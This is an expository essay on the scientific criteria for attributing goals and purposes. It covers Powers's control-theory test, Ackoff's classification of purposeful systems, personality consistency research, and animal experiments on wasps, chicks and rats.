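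Jonas's alternative, which grounds goals in the need to stay alive, does not easily explain why people go on hunger strike. It also doesn't separate goals from functions, since an animal needs its heart to beat but does not aim at each heartbeat. So need may be part of what makes a goal an animal's own, but an observer still has to find out which outcomes the animal is pursuing.

### Powers's test for a controlled quantity

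The control theorist William Powers devised an experimental test for purpose. His paper *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) argues that psychologists had misread a diagram in Wiener's book *Cybernetics*. They took the arrow labelled "input" to be a stimulus, but it is the reference signal, the value with which the system compares what it senses, such as a thermostat's setting. People set the reference signals of machines, but an organism's are set by internal processes that nobody outside can access directly. Powers wrote that "purpose" is another name for a reference signal set within an organism.

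He held that a control system controls what it senses, and varies its output as much as necessary to do so. Let *q* be the sensed quantity, *q*\* its value when nothing disturbs it, and *d* the change that a disturbance would cause by itself. In simplified notation, Powers's result is:

*q* − *q*\* = *d* / (1 − *G*)

*G* is the loop gain, which measures how strongly a change in the sensed quantity acts back on that quantity through the system and its surroundings. If there is no feedback, *G* is zero and the disturbance has its full effect. If *G* is −30, a typical minimum in Powers's experiments, the disturbance has only about 3 per cent (1/31) of its full effect.

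In the simplest of these experiments, a practised subject used a stick to keep a bar of light level with the middle of a screen. A computer added a smoothly varying random disturbance, so the bar's position was always the sum of the disturbance and the stick's position. The subject could detect the disturbance only through its effect on the bar. The stick's movements mirrored the disturbance almost perfectly, with a correlation normally above 0.99, while their correlation with the bar's movements was normally below 0.1. An experimenter looking for the stimulus that produced the movements would have dismissed the bar, although it was the only thing the subject could see moving.

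Powers warned that control can look like a simple response to a stimulus. A bird whose eyes are fixed in its head turns its head to follow a bug, and the two movements match so well that the bug seems to trigger the turn, as a puff of air triggers a blink. But if the bird is keeping the bug's image in the same place on its retina, geometry determines how far its head must turn, so we can learn nothing from the match about the mechanism inside the bird.

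To find out what a system controls, an observer guesses at a quantity and disturbs it. The observer then calculates how much the quantity should vary if the system's movements were unrelated to the disturbance, and compares this with how much it does vary. Powers's measure is the stability factor:

*S* = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

If the quantity varies as much as expected, *S* is zero and the system is not controlling it. A negative *S* means the system's behaviour steadies the quantity, and a positive *S* means the behaviour makes it vary more.

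Powers demonstrated the test with four bars on the screen, each with its own disturbance. A single stick moved all four, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. The subject picked one bar and held it as steady as possible. In an invented example, each disturbance alone would give its bar a variance of 100, and so would the stick's movements alone. Variances from unrelated sources add up, so each bar's expected variance is 200.

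| Bar | Expected variance | Observed variance | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 210 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 200 | 185 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 200 | 4 | −6.07 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The subject was evidently holding bar 3. In Powers's experiments, *S* was typically between −4 and −9 for the bar the subject had chosen. For the other bars, it was between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs.

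Powers also required a check that stops the system from sensing the quantity. When he covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, the subject could no longer control that bar, but covering the other bars made no difference. Unlike Nagel's conditions, this check excludes the weight on a spring. A stiff spring also reduces the effect of a push, but it has no sense organ to cover.

The test has the same weakness as Singer's dinner invitations, because an observer can only test quantities he has thought of. Powers also asked subjects to hold steady some feature of the display other than the position of a single bar, such as keeping two bars level with each other while both wandered up and down. An observer who tested each bar separately might find no control. He would have to test the difference between their positions. Powers counted at least sixteen features that a subject could control.

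A thermostat also passes the test, so the test identifies what a system controls but doesn't show that the goal is the system's own. Powers would point out that a user sets the thermostat's reference, but permanently gluing the dial in place would not give the thermostat a goal of its own.

Powers's subjects also kept the bar in the middle because an experimenter had asked them to. The difference is that they could have decided to keep it somewhere else. Powers observes that the experimenter could then only stop the experiment and persuade them to change their minds. The ability to change one's goal separates the top level of Ackoff's classification from the levels below.

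### Ackoff's ladder

Ackoff had written about machines and purpose since at least 1950, when he and C. W. Churchman published "Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics" in the journal *Social Forces*. Simon's *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) lists their article with the 1943 paper and the exchange with Taylor.

In 1971, Ackoff ranked systems by how much they choose, using a distinction between reactions and responses. A reaction is a change that another event is sufficient to cause, as when turning a switch makes a light go on. A response also requires another event, but that event is not sufficient to cause it. For example, a person may turn on a light because it is getting dark, but she could also leave it off.

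| Type of system | Ackoff's example | How it behaves | What this step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | A heating system with a thermostat | Reacts in only one way to each event, but its different reactions all produce the same state | A constant result in changing conditions |
| Goal-seeking | An electronic rat that solves mazes | Responds to the same event in different ways until it produces a particular state | A choice of means |
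| Purposive | A computer told which game to play | Seeks different goals, depending on how it starts, but the goals have something in common | Several goals, which circumstances select |
| Purposeful | A human being | Can produce different outcomes in the same conditions, and the same outcome in different ways | A choice of goals |

Ackoff puts the thermostat on the lowest level, even though it works by feedback, because it cannot choose what to do and so cannot learn to do it better. He puts a compass there too, because it points to the magnetic north pole in many different surroundings. The marble also meets that standard, so being on the lowest level does not show that a system has a goal.

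The electronic rat turns right when it runs into a wall. If a wall stops it again, it goes the opposite way, and if that fails too, it goes back the way it came. With a memory, it can take the successful route immediately on its next trial. Ackoff regards the rat's turns as a choice of means because the same event, running into a wall, leads to different movements. But the rat must somehow register how many times a wall has just stopped it. If we count "a second wall in a row" as a separate event, each event produces exactly one movement, and the rat reacts as rigidly as the thermostat. It clearly differs from the thermostat, though, in that it keeps searching until something works.

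The computer can play noughts and crosses or draughts. It chooses its own moves, but an instruction from outside usually decides which game it plays. Ackoff calls winning its purpose because winning is common to both games.

A purposeful system can change its goals while conditions stay the same. This is the most demanding test because it rules out the most obvious other explanation for a change of goal, which is a change in conditions. If the computer is told to play draughts on Monday and noughts and crosses on Tuesday, its instructions explain the difference. But if a woman with both tea and coffee in her kitchen makes tea on Monday and coffee at the same hour on Tuesday, and nothing around her has changed, something about her must explain the difference.

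Conditions are never exactly the same, since she may have slept badly on Monday night, for example. If the test required every detail of her brain and surroundings to be identical on both mornings, she would presumably make the same drink unless chance intervened, and nobody would ever pass. Ackoff's definition of a system's state avoids this by including only the properties relevant to a particular piece of research. But then whether someone counts as choosing her goals depends partly on which properties the researcher considers relevant.

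Chance can also make a system seem purposeful. Suppose an engineer connects the computer to a roulette wheel, and each spin determines which game it plays. The computer pursues different goals under constant conditions, and it can win each game in many ways, so it seems to satisfy Ackoff's definition of a purposeful system. But it doesn't choose its goals, just as it didn't when a person gave it instructions. The woman's choice of drink may look just as random over two mornings. An observer would have to watch her for much longer, in many situations, to find out whether her choices form a pattern of her own.

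## How can personality diagnosis show that a purpose is the individual's own?

Suppose the observer watches the woman for a hundred mornings instead of two, and she makes tea on 88 of them. If nearly everyone in her country drinks tea at that hour, this is better evidence about the country than about her. But if all her neighbours drink coffee, and she makes tea at home, at work and on holiday, something about her must explain it. Personality diagnosis means establishing that an individual's choices stay recognisable across many situations and differ from those of the rest of its class.

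Singer's study of A through B, C and D could show what most members of a class want, but not whether A is an exception. C. West Churchman, who had studied with Singer, worked on the problem with Ackoff. Their paper *An experimental measure of personality* (1947) starts from Singer's view that mind is behaviour. Churchman and Ackoff wanted to define which behaviour to call mind in a way that scientists could investigate by experiment. Ackoff's later papers contain definitions precise enough to show how an experimenter might measure an individual's purposes.

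### Choice, efficiency and relative value

Ackoff (1962), in *A definitial note on cooperation, conflict, and competition*, describes an individual's situation with three kinds of number:

- *P*ᵢ is the probability that the individual will choose course of action *i*.
- *E*ᵢⱼ is the efficiency of that course of action for outcome *j*, meaning the probability that *j* will occur if the individual chooses *i*.
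- *V*ⱼ is the relative value of outcome *j* to the individual.

An individual is in a "purposeful state" if it has some probability of choosing each of at least two courses of action and values at least one outcome that both might produce, but with different probabilities. In other words, it wants something and can pursue it in different ways, some more likely to work than others.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A man cycles to work on 80 days out of 100 and takes the bus on the other 20. Cycling gets him there on time 90 per cent of the time, and the bus 60 per cent. If punctuality is the only thing he values, we can set its relative value at 1 and work out the expected value of his situation:

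*EV* = Σ *P*ᵢ*E*ᵢⱼ*V*ⱼ = (0.8 × 0.9 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.6 × 1) = 0.84

If he cycled every day, the expected value would be 0.90. But one day in five he takes the bus, which makes him late more often. He may not know how unreliable the bus is, or he may want something besides punctuality. If he takes the bus mostly when it rains, he probably wants to stay dry.

The first explanation matters because people act on their beliefs about efficiencies, which can differ from the actual efficiencies. Ackoff's earlier paper *Towards a Behavioral Theory of Communication* connects information with the probabilities of a person's choices. If someone tells the cyclist how often the bus is late, he may stop taking it even though he wants the same things as before. An observer who didn't know about the conversation might think his goals had changed.

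Ackoff defines the relative value of an outcome as the probability that an individual will produce it when the individual could have any outcome in the set with certainty. The outcome with the highest relative value is the preferred one, and a goal is a preferred outcome that the individual can obtain within a specified period. Ackoff calls a preferred outcome that takes longer an objective. For a pupil in her first year of high school, moving up to the second year is a goal and graduating is an objective.

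The requirement of certainty separates what people want from what they can get. Suppose the woman's coffee machine usually fails, so she makes tea on 80 mornings out of 100. After it is repaired, she makes coffee on 70 mornings and tea on 30. The relative value of coffee is therefore 0.7 and that of tea 0.3, although her choices before the repair suggested that she preferred tea.

"She makes coffee because she values it more" is informative even if relative value is only a frequency of choice, because the observer can measure the value in one situation and use it to predict what she will do in another. If she prefers coffee, then when the machine breaks again she should be readier to walk to a café for coffee than she would be to walk there for tea if the kettle broke. The explanation would be circular, meaning just that she makes coffee often because she makes it often, only if it implied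 nothing about her other choices.

However, frequencies are a poor measure of how much someone wants something. A woman who alternates between tea and coffee because she likes variety gives each a relative value of 0.5. So does someone who doesn't care which she drinks, and so does the computer that chooses its games with a roulette wheel. The order of the choices would probably distinguish the woman who likes variety, since a roulette wheel doesn't alternate so regularly.

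Taken literally, Ackoff's first condition also excludes some very determined people. If a man cycles every day whatever the weather, the probability that he will take the bus is zero, so he does not count as being in a purposeful state with respect to his journey. Yet he seems at least as purposive as the man who gives up when it rains. Ackoff explains that there must be two "potential" courses of action, which suggests that we could repair the condition by counting what the man would do in other circumstances, such as after a puncture.

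### From choices to personality

In *On Purposeful Systems* (1972), Ackoff and the psychologist Fred Emery used these quantities to define personality. On their account, personality is what links the situations a person faces to the choices the person makes. In simplified notation, it is a function that gives a probability for each choice *c* in each situation *s*:

*P*(*c* | *s*, A)

The letter A shows that the function belongs to a particular individual. Suppose 20 of the cyclist's 100 days were wet, and he took the bus on 16 of those and on 4 of the 80 dry days. His colleague also took the bus on 20 of the 100 days, but 4 were wet and 16 were dry. Rain made the cyclist much more likely to take the bus but made no difference to his colleague. On Ackoff and Emery's definition, they have different personalities, at least when it comes to getting to work.

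Nobody could record the whole function for even one person, because the situations someone might face are endless. Researchers therefore have to look for a few differences between people that predict many of their choices. Ackoff and Emery started from Carl Jung's distinction between extraverts and introverts and divided it into two distinctions. People differ in how strongly their surroundings affect them, and in whether they respond by changing their surroundings or themselves. In a cold room, for example, one person turns up the heating and another puts on a jumper.

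Ackoff applied this kind of thinking to alcohol in research with James Emshoff for the brewer Anheuser-Busch. First Key Consulting's *The Godfathers of Beer Consumer Insights* describes the four types of drinker they identified, building on Emery's work. Most drinkers were "reparative" or "social", while "indulgent" and "oceanic" drinkers were much less common. Reparative drinkers typically want to achieve things but have given up some of their ambitions for people they love, and they drink after work to reward themselves. Social drinkers want to get ahead, believe they need other people's approval to do so, and drink to be accepted.

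Two people who order the same beer at six o'clock may have different goals, and we can predict how their behaviour would differ in other conditions. If their colleagues cancelled, the reparative drinker would probably have his beer anyway, since the working day would still be over, while the social drinker would have less reason to.

Ackoff and Emshoff tested their types by inviting people to try four supposedly new brands of beer. Each brand had a commercial aimed at one type of drinker, but all the bottles contained the same beer. Most people preferred the brand aimed at their own type. Taste can't explain this result, so it is good evidence that the types have something to do with what people choose. It is weaker evidence about why they drink, because someone may enjoy a commercial about friendship and still drink mainly to relax.

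First Key Consulting also cites the success of two real campaigns as support. "Miller Time" presented beer as a reward for hard work, whereas in "This Bud's For You" somebody else always bought the main character his beer. But advertisements can sell beer for many reasons. First Key Consulting's writer considers a later campaign an excellent appeal to social drinkers, but two people who worked on it told him they had never heard of the research. He thinks its ideas had become so common in the industry that they used them without knowing their source. They may just as well have noticed for themselves that people like drinking with friends.

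A typology also cannot show by itself that a purpose is the individual's own, because each type is still a class. A man classed as a "reparative drinker" may be an exception who came to the bar to hear the band. Finer classification only makes the class smaller, so at some point the observer has to look at what this particular man does.

### Class, situation or person?

In 1967 the American social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people use three kinds of information to decide whether an act is due to the person or the situation. Consensus is how commonly other people do the same thing in the same situation. Distinctiveness is how far the person does it only in that situation. Consistency is how regularly the person does it when the situation recurs.

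Suppose Anna is reading in a library and looks up when the door opens. The invented figures below show how often, as a percentage, she and other readers look up when this door opens and when other doors open. Each row is a different possible set of observations.

| Anna, this door | Anna, other doors | Others, this door | Others, other doors | Where the explanation probably lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
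| 95 | 94 | 96 | 93 | The class: people look up when doors open |
| 95 | 8 | 96 | 7 | The situation: there is something about this door |
| 95 | 94 | 6 | 5 | The person: there is something about Anna |
| 95 | 8 | 6 | 5 | Anna and this door together |

Anna does the same thing in every row, and her consistency is always high. If she looked up at this door only 10 per cent of the time, we would instead ask what was special about those occasions.

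When everyone looks up at every door, the obvious explanation is that sudden movement attracts attention, so Anna's glance is probably structural. When everyone looks up at only this door, it may have a loud hinge. When only Anna looks up, and she does so at every door, the cause is something about her. She may still have no goal and simply be easily startled, though many people would call this the clearest case of an act that comes from the individual.

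The last row is better evidence of a goal, even though it points to Anna less exclusively. People who want something are usually selective, because only some situations offer them a chance to get it. Perhaps Anna is expecting a friend to come through this door. An observer could check whether she stops looking up once the friend has arrived. A stronger test would be whether she starts watching the garden entrance instead if the friend messages her that he will use it.

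Kelley's model also depends on whom the observer compares Anna with. Her glances are unusual if most of the other readers are students with exams the next day, but normal if she is compared only with people who are waiting for someone. Neither comparison is wrong, so "peculiar to Anna" always means peculiar relative to the group the observer has chosen.

People don't always reason as Kelley described. In an experiment published the same year by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and judged what the writers really thought. Even when the experimenters said that the writers had been assigned a side, the students tended to think that those who defended Castro were more favourable to him than those who criticised him. The assignment should have been enough to explain the essays, since almost anyone given it would have written one. So observers can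 over-attribute attitudes to people, just as Morgan feared that they would over-attribute reasoning to animals.

### How consistent are people?

Personality diagnosis can work only if people have stable patterns of behaviour. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that the evidence for such patterns was much weaker than his colleagues supposed. They expected a person with a trait such as honesty to behave more honestly than other people in most situations. But when researchers compared people's behaviour in one situation with their behaviour in another, the correlation was seldom above about 0.30. At that level, behaviour in the first situation accounts for only about 9 per cent (0.30 squared) of the variation between people in the second.

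Some of the evidence was already forty years old. Theodore Newcomb studied 51 boys at a summer camp in 21 situations, looking for signs of extraversion and introversion. Behaviours that were supposed to reflect the same trait had an average correlation of only about 0.14. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and found that different tests of honesty had an average correlation of about 0.23. A child who copied answers in class was only slightly more likely than other children to take money.

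One reply is that a single act is an unreliable measure of anything. In 1979 Seymour Epstein showed that people are much more consistent when researchers average their behaviour over many occasions. A standard formula in psychological testing explains why. If the average correlation between two single occasions is *r*, the expected correlation between two averages, each taken over *k* comparable occasions, is:

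*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0.2 and *k* is 20, *R* is 4 / 4.8, or about 0.83. The accidents of single occasions largely cancel out, leaving the stable differences between people.

Epstein's reply is a good defence of traits, but averages do not help much in identifying goals. Suppose two colleagues each have 50 conversations with managers and 50 with junior staff, and each gives a compliment in half of the 100. One compliments managers 45 times and junior staff 5 times, while the other compliments each group 25 times. They are equally complimentary on average, but only the first seems to want a promotion. A questionnaire about how friendly someone usually is would not detect this difference either, whether a person or a language model filled it in.

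Mischel's evidence is also weaker against stable goals than against stable traits. A boy at camp who wants the other boys to like him may be loud at dinner, when they enjoy his jokes, and quiet in the tent at night, when they want to sleep. A researcher who measured how much he talked would find him inconsistent, yet he wants the same thing both times. Since purposive behaviour involves changing one's means as conditions change, we should expect people with stable goals to behave differently in different situations.

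This argument is easy to abuse, because with enough imagination we could find a goal behind any inconsistency. If the boy is loud in the tent the next night, we could say that he now wants attention more than approval, and we could explain every other night of the summer the same way. To avoid this, the observer has to predict in advance what the boy will do in a particular situation, or at least show that his pattern repeats.

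### Stable if-then profiles

In a study published in 1994, Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright looked for repeated patterns. They observed 84 children at a residential summer camp for six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. They recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

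The researchers compared each child's behaviour in each situation with what was normal for the other children there, because almost any child is more aggressive after teasing than after praise. The result was a profile of how each child differed from the group in each situation. One boy might be more aggressive than most when adults warned him, but less aggressive than most when other children teased him.

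They then divided each child's encounters into two sets, worked out a profile from each, and correlated the two profiles. If the variation within a profile were only chance, the correlations would average about zero. For verbal aggression, they averaged about 0.47. Profiles for the other kinds of behaviour, such as giving in, were less stable. So at least some of the variation that earlier researchers had treated as inconsistency was a stable part of how individual children behaved.

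The correlation averaged 0.47, but some children had almost identical profiles on both occasions and others had profiles that hardly matched. With only five situations, a single child's correlation can also be high or low by chance. The study is good evidence that stable profiles exist among children like these, but we need enough observations of a particular boy to say that he has one.

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, explain such profiles by how people interpret situations, what they expect and believe, how they feel, and what their goals are. People differ in how readily each of these factors is triggered and how these factors affect one another. If this is right, a goal is only one of several things that shape a profile. The boy who turns aggressive when adults warn him may want to look tough in front of his friends. He may also think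 the warnings are unfair, or be frightened of the adults and lash out without wanting to achieve anything.

His profile doesn't show which of these is true, but an observer can use it to choose which conditions to vary when applying Singer's method to him. If he wants to impress his friends, he should react less when an adult warns him in private. If he is frightened, being alone with the adult may make his reaction worse.

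People seem to use if-then patterns in this way without training. Mendoza-Denton and Mischel, in *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception*, found that observers used a person's stable pattern to infer both motives and traits. Their judgements about traits depended on what they thought the person was trying to do. This doesn't show how often such judgements are right. An observer who notices that the first colleague compliments mainly managers will probably decide that she wants a promotion, but she may instead admire her managers or be shy with junior staff.

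### A fire and a limp

If a theatre catches fire, almost everyone in the audience will make for the exits. A woman who leaves with them is plainly trying to save her life, even though her behaviour doesn't distinguish her from the people around her. If smoke fills the nearest stairway, she will look for another, and if she can't find one, she may break a window. If we required a distinctive pattern of behaviour, we would have to say that there is no evidence of a purpose of her own.

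A person can therefore have a goal that doesn't distinguish her from other people. A purpose can be her "own" in the sense that she is the one pursuing it, or in the sense that it sets her apart. The woman in row F has her own goal only in the first sense. She meets Ackoff's conditions for a purposeful state because she could take either of two stairways, values getting out, and is more likely to get out by one than by the other. Everyone else in the theatre could meet these conditions with the same probabilities and values.

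The fire also shows why Kelley's comparison with other people can mislead. High consensus means the explanation probably lies in something people share, but people can share goals as well as reflexes. To tell which, an observer has to change the conditions for someone in the audience and see whether that person's movements change in a way that still leads outside.

Personality may show in a fire when people have to choose between escaping and something else. One man leaves at once, another goes back for his daughter, and a third goes back for his coat. We can learn from these choices how much each man values other things compared with his own safety, but they don't make it any more certain that the first man wanted to live.

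A limp raises the opposite problem. Suppose a man has limped every day, on every surface, since he broke his leg as a child, and hardly anyone else walks like him. On Kelley's model, the explanation lies in the person, and the pattern is more stable than anything Shoda and colleagues found at camp. But the limp comes from how his leg healed, and like the boy with the tic, he is not pursuing a goal by it.

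Ackoff's definition of relative value deals with the limp better than a simple count of behaviour would, because it concerns what someone does when several outcomes are available, and this man cannot walk evenly. If a surgeon could make that possible, he would probably accept. But applying the definition requires the observer to know what the man can do, which is sometimes in dispute. An insurance company, for example, may suspect that a claimant could walk perfectly well if he wanted to.

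An if-then profile would not settle whether the man limps for a purpose of his own, because real limps have profiles too. An arthritic knee may be worse in the cold, on stairs and after a long drive, and the resulting pattern would be stable and unlike anyone else's. The profile is evidence of a purpose only if the situations that change the limp are connected with an outcome the man might want. If he limps whenever the company's doctor is watching and walks normally at other times, he is probably limping to get the money, although nerves could make a damaged leg stiffer in front of a doctor. The case against him would be stronger if he also changed his means, for example if the company announced that it would decide his claim from a written questionnaire and he stopped limping but reported terrible pain.

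A diagnosis therefore helps most when we already have reason to think someone is pursuing a goal and want to know which one, or whether this person differs from the rest of the class. We would learn from it, for example, that the woman on the way to the corner shop goes out mainly on evenings when her brother is due to ring, whereas her neighbours go when they run out of milk. But a diagnosis can't make an individual peculiarity a goal, and a person can still have a goal that everybody else has too.

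Even behaviour that began as a way of reaching a goal can outlast that goal. A man who has moved house may still turn left out of the station every evening, as he did for years, although he no longer wants to go to his old address. His choice is stable, it is his own, and it once had a purpose. To find out whether it still has one, an observer would have to check whether his behaviour changes when the outcome is no longer worth having. Psychologists have tested this most carefully in rats, by giving them a reward and then making it unpleasant.

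## What have experiments on animals shown?

Some animals carry on with a movement after it has become useless, even when the movement is not a learned habit. The biologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described the best-known case in 1938. When a greylag goose sees an egg just outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, places her bill behind the egg and rolls it back towards her. If an experimenter takes the egg away once she has started, she usually still draws her bill all the way back to the nest.

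An egg wobbles as it rolls, and the goose steers it with small sideways movements of her bill. When the egg was gone, the sideways movements stopped and she went on pulling her bill back in a straight line. So the goose uses feedback to steer the egg, but not to decide whether to keep pulling.

The goose completes the pull even when it has nothing to act on. This is good evidence that the pull is structural, but weaker evidence that she has no goal. A person with a goal can do the same, for example when climbing a dark staircase and expecting one more step. The goose's next action matters more. If she notices the egg still outside the nest, she tries again. This suggests persistence, but the sight of the egg may simply trigger the same pull again. We would have better evidence of a goal if she switched to another method, such as pushing with her foot, when her bill kept failing.

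### The wasp and the cricket

The digger wasp *Sphex* stings a cricket to paralyse it and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside for a moment, comes out and pulls it in. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and again went inside without it. He did this forty times with the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

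*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) shows that this well-known version gives only part of the results Fabre published in 1879. All the wasps Fabre tested in the first colony behaved this way. In a second colony, some distance off, the wasps repeated the visit two or three times and then dragged the cricket straight in. At a third site, the wasps kept repeating the visit. Fabre decided that the second colony was the exception but did not explain why.

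The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the same test on a related species that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day, their wasp went back inside four times before she pulled the grasshopper straight in. The next day she again stopped going inside first after a few trials, and on the last day it took her seven. She could change her routine, but she didn't do so any sooner with repetition.

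H. G. Wells and his co-authors reported both Fabre's forty trials and the Peckhams' result in a single paragraph of *The Science of Life*. Keijzer thinks the engineer Dean Wooldridge found the story there. When Wooldridge retold it in 1963, he left out the Peckhams' wasp and Fabre's name. His readers worked mostly on computers and brains and were unlikely to know the literature on wasps. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was among those who made his version famous.

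Later researchers also got mixed results. Gerard Baerends could make a caterpillar-hunting wasp repeat her routine up to twenty times, but Walter Teschner got no more than three or four repeats from a closely related species. Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different positions around the burrow, in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the routine and drew the prey in, and five gave up searching for it. The remaining four didn't finish for other reasons. If the routine were just part of how every *Sphex* is built, we would expect much less variation.

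The visit may also be useful. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they come out head first, ready to grab the prey. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going in again helped keep the prey from getting stuck in the tunnel. Repeating the visit doesn't show that the wasp lacks a goal, just as a pilot who repeats her checklist after taxiing back to the start of the runway may still be trying to fly somewhere.

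Breaking the routine is not strong evidence of a goal either, because a wasp's tendency to go inside may just weaken with repetition, much as people stop noticing a noise. The cricket test therefore provides little evidence about whether wasps have goals, whichever way a particular wasp behaves.

How wasps feed their young is more informative. The wasps Baerends studied each looked after several nests at once and began by visiting a nest without bringing food. He replaced natural nests with plaster ones so that he could add or remove caterpillars, and found that what a wasp saw on this visit affected how much food she brought for the rest of that day and even the next. Timberlake (2001) describes how Tinbergen moved landmarks around the burrows of digger wasps and showed that a wasp memorises the layout of the landmarks before she leaves to hunt. In 2025 Jeremy Field and colleagues reported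 that wild digger wasps in England could keep track of up to nine nests and generally fed their young in order of age.

These wasps adjust their behaviour to what each larva needs, but this flexibility does not show that the behaviour is purposive, because a torpedo's steering is just as flexible and is still structural. To find out whether a wasp works in order to feed the larva, an experimenter would have to change whether her work gets it fed, and see whether her behaviour changes in response.

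### Tolman's docility

In *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), Edward Tolman counted behaviour as purposive if it is "docile" with respect to an outcome, meaning that the animal changes it when it stops leading to that outcome, and gradually settles on something that works better. A rat that runs into a blind alley in a maze tries another way, and over the following days it makes fewer wrong turns. Tolman thought that a full description of this behaviour would have to mention the food at the end of the maze.

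In an experiment from around 1930, rats that had learned to swim through a flooded maze made almost no errors when they had to run through it. Running takes different movements, so they must have learned something other than a sequence of strokes. In another experiment from that time, Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze without food for ten days, then began to feed them at the end of it. Within a day or so, these rats made about as few errors as rats that had been fed there from the start. They had learned the layout earlier, but had shown little sign of it until they had a reason to reach the end.

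### Chicks and a receding food cup

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested whether an animal can learn to walk away from food in order to get it. Forty hungry chicks were put, one at a time, in a straight runway with a food cup that moved whenever they did, always in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks the cup moved twice as far as they did, and for the other half it moved half as far.

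Suppose the cup moves *k* times as far as the chick, and the chick takes a step of length *s* towards it. Then:

new gap = old gap − (1 − *k*)*s*

If *k* is ½, each step towards the cup closes the gap by half a step, but if *k* is 2, it widens the gap by a whole step. When *k* is 2, the cup catches up with a chick that turns round and walks away.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and a trial succeeded if the chick reached the food within a minute. For some chicks only the cup moved, while for others their whole visible surroundings moved with it.

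| What moved | Successful trials when it moved twice as far as the chick | Successful trials when it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| All the visible surroundings | 22% | 94% |
| Only the cup | 35% | 99% |

The chicks could cope with a moving cup, as long as walking towards it brought them closer. When walking towards it drove it away, most of them just chased it, and some ran so fast that they slipped and fell. On the last day Hershberger turned off the machinery, and chicks from every group reached the cup at least 96 per cent of the time. So hunger and weak legs can't explain the earlier failures.

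Hershberger took the results as support for Powers's view that behaviour is the control of what an animal senses. On this view, the chick chooses what to approach, and a negative feedback loop moves its legs so that the chosen object looks larger. The experiment makes the feedback positive. If so, the chick may have a goal of its own even though the connection between the goal and its legs is structural. However, a chick without any goal would also chase the cup if the sight of food simply made it walk forwards.

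The details count against this simpler explanation. A piece of shiny tape on the runway wall marked the place where the chick and the cup would meet. When only the cup moved, nine of the ten chicks at some stage reached the food four times in a row from the furthest starting point by walking to the tape, turning and eating. A chick that could only walk towards food would not have managed this. But as the days went by, they turned towards the cup earlier and earlier, before reaching the tape, and ended up chasing it back and forth.

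One chick, No. 3, found a way round the problem even though all its surroundings moved. It stood sideways in the runway, watched some tape above the cup, and sidestepped until the tape was directly in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. If it lowered its head too soon, it saw the cup and chased it, as the other chicks did.

Most of the chicks' behaviour was not docile by Tolman's criterion. But they were less than two weeks old and had spent almost their whole lives in small, mostly dark cages. Hershberger allowed that chicks might adapt given much more time. Their failure shows how these chicks approach food, but it would be rash to conclude from it that chickens can't pursue goals.

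### Outcome devaluation

Tolman's test changes what an action leads to. An experimenter can also keep the result the same and change whether the animal wants it. Adams and Dickinson reported the first successful experiment of this kind in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then gave some of them an aversion to the pellets using lithium chloride, which makes rats feel sick.

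| Stage | Rats in the paired group | Rats in the unpaired group | Reason for this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Press a lever for pellets | Do the same | Both groups learn that pressing brings pellets |
| Devaluation, with no lever available | Eat pellets and then fall ill, several times | Eat pellets and fall ill at separate times | Both groups have the same experience of pellets and illness, but only one comes to dislike the pellets |
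| Test | Can press the lever, but no pellets come | The same | Any difference must come from what the rats already know |

In the test, the paired rats pressed the lever less than the unpaired rats, as described in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). Pressing the lever had never made any rat ill, so the paired rats must have learned separately that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting, and then combined the two.

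Experimenters withhold the pellets during the test because even a rat that pressed purely from habit would gradually stop if each press brought a disgusting one, since the bad result would weaken the habit. Without pellets, such a rat can't learn from pressing that the pellets are now disgusting. Both groups will press less as the test goes on without pellets, so the relevant measure is the difference between them.

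Researchers can bring the reward back in a further test to check that the rats have lost interest in it, because a rat that keeps pressing the lever may simply still like the pellets.

### Does the rat know that it has gone off the sugar?

Balleine and Dickinson found that rats that had fallen ill once after drinking a sugar solution went on pressing a lever for it as much as before, unless they had tasted it again in the meantime. The rats apparently had to taste the solution to find out that they no longer liked it. Similarly, a man who falls ill the night after eating oysters may order them again the following week and discover only when the plate arrives that he can't face them.

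The psychologist Robert Rescorla got a different result. After one bout of illness, his rats worked less for the food that had preceded it, although they had not tasted that food again. Balleine and colleagues thought the results might differ because of how close each action was to the reward. Their rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to drink. Rescorla's rats had no panel, so pressing was the last thing they did before reaching the reward.

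Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever in a fixed order. Half had to pull first and half had to press first. After one session with sugar solution as the reward, eight rats were injected with lithium chloride immediately and eight were injected six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no reward available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action equally often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again made rats perform the first action less often but did not affect the second.

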